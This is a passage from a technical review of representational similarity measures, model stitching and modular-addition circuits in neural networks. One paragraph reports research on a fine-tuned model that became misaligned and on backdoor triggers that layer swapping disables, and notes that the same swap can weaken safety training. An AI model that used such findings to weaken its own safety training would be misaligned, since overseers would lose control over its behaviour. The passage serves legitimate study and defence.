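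This doesn't make CCA the best measure, because real layers have many directions along which they vary little. These directions carry mostly noise, but the average correlation counts each of them as much as a direction with large variation. CKA has the opposite bias. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) analyzes two layers that differ only in the size of their variation along each direction. The CCA distance between them is zero, Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences in size, and CKA depends on products of squared sizes, so the directions with the most variation dominate it.

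### Tests against behavior

Researchers had mostly justified these measures by intuition until Ding and colleagues tested them against how networks behave. They began with copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. The seventh layers of two copies were further apart, as measured by PWCCA, than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. This suggests that PWCCA picks up too much noise.

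CKA missed changes that lowered a probe's accuracy. The researchers deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a bigger difference than it does between models trained from different random seeds. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified movie reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, with 50% expected from guessing. Procrustes distance reached the same threshold after about 85% of the directions were deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

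They then measured how well each distance tracked differences in performance, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

| What varied among the BERT models | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
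| Random start of fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The first two rows concern information that a probe can read from a layer, and the last three concern the whole model's accuracy on unusual inputs. The 100 models in the third row performed about equally well on ordinary inputs, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Encouragingly, the distances contained some information about these differences, even though they came from activations on ordinary inputs. The last two rows show that this can't be relied on, although Ding and colleagues note that the accuracies in those tests also varied less.

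Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, reached a similar result by ablation. They removed groups of units and compared each similarity measure with the change in what a linear decoder could read and the change in the network's own performance. All the measures tracked the change in decoding better than the change in performance.

The most favorable results come from vision. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image models on 20 datasets. For each measure, they correlated the similarity of each pair of models' representations with the similarity of the pair's classifications. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA. Linear predictivity, which neuroscientists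 often use, scores how well a linear map predicts one network's activations from another's.

Two features of this study probably raise the correlations. First, the classifications came from new linear layers that the researchers trained on each model's activations, not from the models' own outputs. This is closer to how *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines function, and under that definition similar representations guarantee similar function. Second, some of the 19 models were untrained, and any measure that separates trained from untrained networks will track behavior to some extent. Procrustes distance and CKA were among the best at separating them.

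Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, set a harder test. ReSi is a benchmark of 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets. For two of its six tests, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, and checked whether pairs with more similar last layers also had more similar accuracy and more similar output probabilities. These are the correlations for BERT on movie reviews and for ResNet18, an image classifier, on photographs:

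| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, probabilities | ResNet18, accuracy | ResNet18, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Neighbor overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 |

No measure did well everywhere. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for networks that process graphs. Another test is particularly relevant to safety because it checks whether a measure can separate networks that learned to rely on a planted shortcut from networks that didn't. CKA did this perfectly for ResNet18, with a score of 1, but scored only 0.38 for BERT, where the best measures reached 0.64. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to test measures that compare several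 layers at once, also calls performance "very task-dependent".

Similarity scores and behavior can even move in opposite directions. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The second attention layer does this with queries and keys that encode each position's nesting depth, so one would expect models with similar queries and keys to make the same predictions.

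The researchers trained three models at each of five widths, from 16 to 256. Wider models had more similar queries and keys, as measured by CKA, but they agreed less often on sentences with deeper nesting than any in training. People largely understand the method these networks use, yet similarity in the queries and keys, the obvious place to look, tracked the models' agreement less closely than similarity in the output of the second layer's MLP.

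### What distorts the scores

A few extreme activations can dominate CKA. If one of 101 inputs produces activations 100 times larger than the rest in both networks, its diagonal entry in each similarity matrix is about 10,000 times larger than a typical one. CKA is then close to 1 even if the networks represent the other 100 inputs in unrelated ways.

Too few inputs also inflate CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated layers get a positive score that grows with the ratio of units to inputs. For two layers of random noise with d units each and n inputs, linear CKA averages about d/(n + d), which is 0.89 for 8,192 units and 1,024 inputs. Real activations vary along fewer directions than noise, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still makes wide models look more alike than narrow ones. Nearest-neighbor overlap hardly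 has this problem, because its expected value for unrelated layers is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors, however wide the layers are. With ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

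Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth by shuffling. They pair each input's activations in one network with a random other input's activations in the other, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. They keep only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, and rescale it so that a perfect score is still 1. If that threshold is 0.85, for example, a raw score of 0.90 becomes (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.33. When they report the best match among many layers, they repeat the search for each shuffle.

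Shuffling doesn't help with confounded inputs. If half of the photographs are bright and half are dark, two networks that both respond to brightness will have similar matrices even if they recognize objects in different ways. Gröger and colleagues point to a 2022 correction by Cui and others, which uses regression to remove the part of each matrix explained by the similarity of the raw inputs. According to Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, RSA has also led to contradictory findings in neuroscience, particularly when researchers compare primate vision with deep networks.

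### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These distortions matter for the best-known claim about similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and text are like different shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should end up representing that world.

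Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by nearest-neighbor overlap and found that models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also took 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether the same items were neighbors in both. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. Language models with closer matches also did better on tests of common sense and math.

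This is evidence about capability, which differs from agreement because two models can each answer 70% of the questions correctly and miss different ones.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict the same world and their training pairs examples that show the same state of that world. Ordinary language models are instead trained to predict the next token, which may be why their representations only partly match those of vision models.

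Gröger and colleagues reran the comparison with their correction on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correction lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the dispute arises because the Platonic claim requires the strictest kind of match, but its evidence comes from neighbor overlap, which is among the loosest.

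Even when two models agree about which items are neighbors, they may agree only on broad categories. In a set of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, added more images and captions so that each item had closer neighbors. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, held steady as the collection grew, so the fall isn't just a result of having more items to choose from. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

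They also found that the link with capability levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) disputes this and finds that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative. Both findings could be correct for the question each study addressed, since overlap on broad categories can keep rising without any agreement on fine detail.

Neither side in this debate compares the models' answers. Two models that share categories will probably both recognize a car, but shared categories don't help much in predicting whether both will refuse a borderline request, because refusal depends on finer distinctions.

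Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, examined finer distinctions in 16 language models, using a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby sentences. The average score was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 in the smallest neighborhoods, which contained 0.5% of the sentences. Distances between nearby sentences vary less, which tends to lower any correlation, so some of this drop may not reflect real disagreement.

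This need not contradict the Aristotelian view, because Gröger and colleagues ask which kind of agreement grows as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla ask which kind is stronger within a given pair of models. Gröger and colleagues also look at which inputs are neighbors, whereas Wu and Khosla compare how the distances among them rank.

Wu and Khosla then tested which features of a sentence the agreement depends on. They compared one model's distances between original sentences with another model's distances between original and altered ones. Changes such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" cut the score from 0.43 to 0.18. But swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly affected it. That swap changes the correct answer to "Who gave the advice?", so a high score on such sentences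 is weak evidence that two models would answer alike. Even for lists of made-up words, the models' representations had a score of 0.31, so some of the agreement has nothing to do with meaning.

### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) directly compares models' representations with their answers. Usama and Chang gave 16 language models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) 200 problems each in math, science, common sense and truthfulness (questions that invite popular misconceptions). They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Most of their results concern the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

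| Condition | Average CKA between models |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (at least 10 of 14 correct) | 0.830 |
| Problems on which the two models give different answers | 0.951 |
| Problems on which they give the same answer | 0.906 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
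| Trained models | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. If models became alike by representing reality correctly, they should instead be most alike on the problems they solve. Nearest-neighbor overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones. The pattern persisted when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and it was stronger in four models without instruction tuning (0.962 for hard problems and 0.827 for easy ones).

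They suggest that attention explains it. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved. A model that spreads its attention evenly roughly averages the whole prompt, which leaves less room for differences between models. The evidence is only correlational, with coefficients of about 0.4 to 0.5 in absolute value.

Math was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas science questions can be answered correctly in many ways. They proposed this after seeing the result and say that it needs independent testing. On common-sense questions, the gap between hard and easy problems was only 0.007. So the main finding is based on two of the four subjects, science (a gap of 0.110) and truthfulness (0.084).

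The trained models' average CKA of 0.612 overall is also hard to reconcile with their averages of 0.83 or more within each group of problems. A shortage of inputs may have inflated the within-group scores. The hard group has 201 problems and the easy group 224, while the models have thousands of units per layer, and Usama and Chang did not correct for this by shuffling. The shortage probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, because they are similar in size and neighbor overlap, which is much less prone to this bias, also shows a gap.

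Comparing CKA on problems where two models give the same answer with CKA on problems where they give different answers is less reliable, because the number of problems in each set varies between pairs of models and a smaller set inflates CKA. Even so, a raw CKA above 0.9 doesn't guarantee that two models will give the same answer.

Untrained models also had higher neighbor overlap than trained ones (0.592 versus 0.435), so the finding about them doesn't depend on CKA alone. It suggests that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design, and that training makes models less alike. This counts against the idea that training brings them together, although Huh and colleagues' claim is about trained models that differ in capability.

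The drop after the "decision" should be interpreted cautiously. Usama and Chang place the decision at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct. Information about correctness becomes readable at that layer, but the model may settle on an answer at a different one. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and don't explain how this fits with the 0.274 after the decision.

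Their last claim is that models share information about correctness but don't use it. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers were correct, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time. Shuffling the labels gave 55%, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%, so the probe improves on that guess by only about three percentage points.

To test whether models use information about correctness, the researchers removed the directions that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, only 1.5% of answers changed, or about one of 70 if every model took part. With a larger set of problems and eight models, 5.5% of answers changed on average, and between 3% and 7% in each model. Removing a single attention head changed up to 63% of answers in one model, though this disrupts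 far more than information about correctness. The small effect of removing the directions is not much evidence that the models don't use this information, because the probe was so weak that those directions may have held little of it.

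## What does it show when part of one network works inside another?

Model stitching tests whether a layer in one network can take the place of a layer in another, which similarity scores such as CKA don't test. A researcher feeds activations from the first part of one network into the last part of another and measures how well the combination performs. Good performance is weaker evidence that the two networks represent their inputs in similar ways than it once seemed, because newer experiments have produced it with networks that use quite different information, and even with random noise in place of a network.

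### The procedure

A researcher starts with two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and keeps the sender's layers up to some point and the receiver's layers after it, with all their weights fixed. A small new layer, the stitch, connects the two parts. It is usually linear and applies the same map at every position in an image or to every token in a text. The researcher trains only the stitch, normally on the receiver's task, and then compares the joined network's accuracy on new inputs with the receiver's own. If the receiver scores 92% and the joined network 90%, the stitching penalty is two percentage points.

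The networks need a stitch between them because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), and when they joined image networks without a trained stitch, the error rate was above 99%. The stitch also has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself from almost any network's representations.

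A linear stitch can undo any invertible linear change to the sender's layer, including the stretching that altered the similarity matrix in the two-unit network above. It can also drop units that the receiver doesn't need. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that adding 1,000 random units to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can give those units zero weight.

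Stitching can also detect lost information that CKA misses. In the example with chemistry and cooking prompts, if the copy without the harm unit were stitched into a network that flags harmful prompts, the combined network would do no better than guessing, even though that copy's CKA is 0.99.

### Why success looked like similarity

Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to know whether separately trained image networks contain different information or arrange the same information differently. They stitched early layers from other networks into AlexNet, an early image classifier that had a 43% error rate on photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The error stayed at 43% when they used the first layer of a network trained to recognize places, but rose to 65% when they used its first five layers. With the first five layers of another ImageNet network, the error was 50%. They concluded that early layers are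 generic and later ones are more specific to the task.

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to decide between two accounts of how networks learn. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks all learn roughly the same representations. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network learns different representations, so one network's layers should not work in another.

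The results supported the "Anna Karenina" view that successful networks learn similar representations. Image classifiers trained from different random starts could be joined at any layer with an accuracy loss of no more than about three percentage points. In one comparison between a network trained with labels and one trained mostly without them, CKA, a measure of representational similarity, varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the accuracy loss never exceeded 3%. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues took this as a sign that better networks learn better versions of the same representations.

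To check that the stitch wasn't learning the task by itself, they also tried an untrained sender with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

### Late layers in early positions

Bansal and colleagues stitched only between matching layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried every combination of layer blocks in all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image networks. Late blocks of the sender worked well in almost any earlier position in the receiver, although the researchers had expected each block to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a neighbor or two.

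This is puzzling if stitching measures similarity, because early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges, while late layers mostly encode the class of the object. The stitch may only have to pass on the class, which late layers represent clearly. Or it may produce activations unlike any the receiver normally gets that still lead to the right answer, which Hernandez and colleagues call "hacking". They measured how far the stitch's output was from the receiver's normal activations, but the distances didn't settle the question.

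Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence of hacking. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell normal activations from abnormal ones. Most stitches trained on the task produced activations that the detector could distinguish from the receiver's normal ones, often with an AUROC close to 1, even though the joined networks were usually very accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and initialized the stitch to leave the activations unchanged.

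### Colors, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks they knew used different information. They colored the backgrounds of handwritten digits, one color per digit, so a network could classify the images by either shape or color. The receiver had learned from digits on randomly colored backgrounds, so it had to use shape. The sender had learned to identify the background color and ignore the digit. On images where digit and color agreed, the receiver alone scored 97.8% and the joined network 99.9%, so the two networks are compatible by the usual standard.

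The sender's layers may still have carried some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain patches of color, took a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on color patches alone. They then replaced the sender with random noise by choosing a random point in activation space for each class and scattering artificial activations around it. They also used photographs from ten classes to stitch an ImageNet network into one that classifies recordings of birdsong.

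| Sender | Receiver's original task | Receiver's own accuracy | Accuracy of joined network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color-patch network | Greyscale digits | 99.0% | 100% at every layer tested |
| Clustered random noise | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.1% | Below 5% at the two earliest points, 96.6% to 100% at the four later ones |
| ImageNet network, ten classes | Birdsong, ten classes | 78.0% | 15.4% at the earliest point, 88.4% just before the final layer |

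Smith and colleagues think these stitches work largely because the sender's classes form well-separated clusters. Suppose the color network gives red patches activations near (1, 0) and green patches activations near (0, 1), while the digit network gives zeros activations near (2, 1) and ones activations near (−1, 3). A stitch that turns (a, b) into (2a − b, a + 3b) sends red to (2, 1) and green to (−1, 3), so the receiver's remaining layers label red patches "0" and green patches "1". A red patch with slightly different activations, (0.9, 0.1), goes to (1.7, 1.2), which is still close to the zeros. The stitch only has to map the sender's clusters onto the receiver's, regardless of which features of the inputs produced them.

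When the researchers spread the noise clusters out, accuracy in a digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, a small drop in the predicted direction. A more striking test used a digit network stitched to itself, with the labels shifted by one so that a 7 had to come out as an 8. This worked at the later layers, even though the network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart.

The birdsong result is weaker than it looks. The joined network beat the receiver's own accuracy only when the stitch came just before the final layer. The stitch and that layer are both linear, so together they form a linear classifier on the ImageNet network's activations. The 88.4% accuracy mostly reflects how well those activations separate ten kinds of photograph, and is almost no evidence about the birdsong network.

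### Is this a fair test?

One objection is that nobody trained these receivers to classify color patches, noise or photographs. Bansal and colleagues mostly joined networks that could already do the task on which they trained the stitch. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they departed from this setting, but argue that they had to in order to exclude leaked information about shape. Their experiment with colored digits can't exclude the leak, but it stays within the setting because both networks classify those images well by themselves, so each experiment makes up fairly well for the other's weakness.

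A more serious problem is that the untrained control sender also reached 100% with color patches, presumably because plain colors are so easy to separate that even random weights keep them apart. By the standard of Bansal and colleagues, the stitch is therefore learning too much for the test to be informative. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using a random sender to measure this unwanted learning.

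But the control would not have removed every false match. In the colored-digit experiment, untrained senders also produced higher accuracy than the receiver had on its own, and the color network produced higher accuracy than they did. Someone who compared the two would have wrongly concluded that training on color had made the sender more compatible with a network that uses shape.

The results are also evidence against using stitching to judge which of two representations is better. Stitching the color-patch network into the digit network raised accuracy on the colored digits from 97.8% to 99.9%, and stitching in the opposite direction raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%, so by this measure each network would be better than the other. Stitching the digit network into itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, which suggests that the stitch itself adds some capacity. *Revisiting Model Stitching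 In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) controls for this added capacity by inserting the same stitch layer into the sender alone and the receiver alone.

A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because there may be no suitable linear map or training may not have found it. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise into one network of a different design, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitch's random starting weights. The sender may also be a weaker network. Smith and colleagues suspect this explains why a network trained on repainted photographs, in which texture is no longer a clue, reached at most 49% accuracy when stitched into an ordinary ImageNet network, although stitching in the other direction worked.

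Balogh and Jelasity still treat a failed stitch as useful evidence of a difference, because a method that finds matches so easily should find one if it exists. That seems right if the stitch fails from several random starts and the sender does well on its own task.

### Matching activations directly

One fix is direct matching, which doesn't train the stitch on the task. The researcher chooses the linear map that brings the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's own for the same inputs, and only then measures accuracy. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which Balogh and Jelasity solve with 100 images and no labels. In the color-patch example, the stitch would be fitted to the activations that the digit network itself produces for a red patch, so nothing would push it toward the activations for a zero.

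Balogh and Jelasity compared the methods on a basic check. Given a layer, a method should rate that same layer as the most similar one in its own network, and the corresponding layer as the most similar one in a network trained from a different random start. They used ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, and counted how often each method chose correctly:

| Method | Own network, ResNet-18 | Own network, transformer | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, transformer |
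|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Stitches trained on the task often gave a layer a higher similarity score with some other layer than with itself. Direct matching never did this, but no method could reliably pair up layers across transformers.

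Balogh and Jelasity also ran tests like those of Ding and colleagues, using probe accuracy. Direct matching scored by accuracy had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 in all 12 comparisons, while CKA's ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

Direct matching is meant to reproduce all of the receiver's activations, whether or not later layers use them, so it can rule out a pair of layers that would be interchangeable in practice.

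### Inputs that only one network confuses

Direct matching can still be fooled when different clues always occur together. If every cat photograph contains a red pixel, a network that detects the pixel and a network that detects the cat will both have a "cat" cluster, and a linear map can connect the two. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, therefore look at what each network ignores:

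1. Start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the stitching point are almost the same as for a real photograph, such as one of a cat.
2. Give this artificial image to both the joined network and the original receiver, and train the stitch to make the joined network respond as the receiver does.
3. Measure how closely the two agree on real photographs.

The stitch learns a connection that works on real photographs of cats if the receiver also classifies the artificial image as a cat. A receiver that relies on other clues responds to the image in a way that has little to do with cats, so the stitch learns a connection that fails on real photographs. The paper calls this property forward–backward compatibility. Ordinary stitching tests only the forward part, which is whether later layers can use the sender's activations.

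One experiment used a sender trained on photographs with an added pixel whose color revealed the class. This sender did barely better than chance on photographs without the pixel. Yet ordinary stitching into a normally trained receiver and direct matching both gave high agreement at deep layers. Under the new test, agreement quickly fell to chance. It fell less for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its random starting weights.

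In another experiment, the revealing pixels appeared only in the images used to fit and test the stitch, so neither network had been trained on them. All the ordinary methods, including direct matching, still made use of the pixels. The new test greatly reduced this use and often nearly eliminated it. It also revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes). These two kinds of network had appeared similar in earlier stitching experiments.

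No independent measure of true similarity exists to check these results against, so Athanasiadis and colleagues rely on pairs of networks that ought to differ. One version of their test failed on a larger vision transformer, where it measured poor agreement between the network and itself. The artificial images start out as noise, so a disagreement about them may not matter for everyday photographs, but it matters more to a safety inspector, who has to worry about unusual inputs.

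### Stitching language models

Researchers have stitched language models, but the experiments that exposed false matches all used networks that classify or reconstruct images or recordings. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models from the same family, mainly as a way to move probes and other tools between them. They fitted the stitches by direct matching and measured the error in predicting the next token, where lower is better:

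| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six joined models predict text worse than either original model. The gap is tiny when the small GPT-2 model is stitched into the medium one, but the small Gemma model stitched into the large one typically gives the correct token a probability 2.5 times lower than the large model does alone. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give an error of 10.8, so the models are clearly compatible to a large extent. Chen and colleagues see this as support for weak universality. The stitches were never trained to predict tokens, which makes hacking less likely, but the models in each pair were trained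 on the same data.

Engineers also stitch language models together to get a model of intermediate size. *KLAS* (2026), for example, joins the early layers of a Llama model with one billion parameters to later layers of one with three billion. The aim is a good trade-off between size and accuracy, and a joined model's usefulness doesn't necessarily show that the original models have similar representations.

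Stitching a model to its own fine-tuned version can work without any trained layer. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran both versions on the same input and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. They tried this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Replacing the activations at layer 20 cut its rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from about 36% to 5%. Its medical advice also improved but was still much worse than the original model's.

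Disabling backdoors required swapping at later layers. In one small model, the trigger kept working almost every time until the swap was more than halfway through the layers, and it stopped working entirely when the swap was about 77% of the way through. This is less surprising because the original model's layers do most of the computation at that point. The same kind of swap can also weaken safety training, while random noise of the same size did not in those experiments.

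Sharma and Trivedi didn't train a stitching layer, so no such layer could have learned to match up unrelated clusters. Their result is therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned layers can still use the original model's activations. But the two versions share most of their training history, unlike separately trained models.

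## Do networks that behave alike compute in the same way?

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, but it doesn't reveal the steps by which either network reaches its answer. Researchers trace circuits to find those steps, and have done so most thoroughly in small networks trained on arithmetic. Networks trained on the same arithmetic task tend to share a general method and differ in the details, so whether they compute in the same way depends on how detailed a description of the method is. Language models are harder to judge because several different circuits can pass the same tests as explanations of one model's behavior.

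### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers usually replace 12 with a prime p, such as 59. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 possible pairs, so researchers can check the network's answer on every one.

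A network can solve the task with angles. It places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding the angles wa and wb gives w(a + b), and sums that differ by p land on the same point because their angles differ by whole turns. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Numbers next to the correct answer on the circle score almost as high, so trained networks add up the scores from several frequencies. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, and only the correct answer scores highest on every circle.

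Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in a small transformer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the "clock" and described a second method, the "pizza", in networks that also answer every question correctly. The two methods differ in how they combine the points for a and b.

The clock multiplies coordinates, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.

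A transformer's attention part can supply the multiplication. The pizza only averages the two points, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the center at half the angle of the correct answer. The MLP then has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting scores are:

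- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the center. On an ordinary clock face, with k = 1, the correct answers to three sums score as follows:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 1 | 0.26 |
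| 10 + 4 = 2 | 300° and 120° | 1 | 0 |

For 10 + 3, the midpoint is at 15° and 0.26 from the center. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. In the last row, 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the center and the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of zero. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor for 0 and 29 is only 0.03. A pizza network can get such sums right because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

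### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so it could only add the two numbers' embeddings (the lists of values that stand for them).

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

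Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among sums with the same a − b, as a fraction of how much it varies among all sums. In the pizza algorithm, this logit depends on a − b, so a low value suggests that a network uses that algorithm. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two embeddings affect the logits in the same way. They do if the network adds the embeddings first, but generally don't if it multiplies them.

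The most direct evidence came from keeping a single circle in the constant-attention network. The pizza formula then explained 99.2% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 75.4% for the clock formula. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular values of a − b, as expected when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logits, so part of this difference appears in the networks' outputs. The two networks give the same answers but are most confident on different sums.

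Zhong and colleagues then varied attention gradually between constant and standard. Networks shifted from the pizza method to the clock method as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to shift. Some networks appeared to mix the two methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

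### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all use one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

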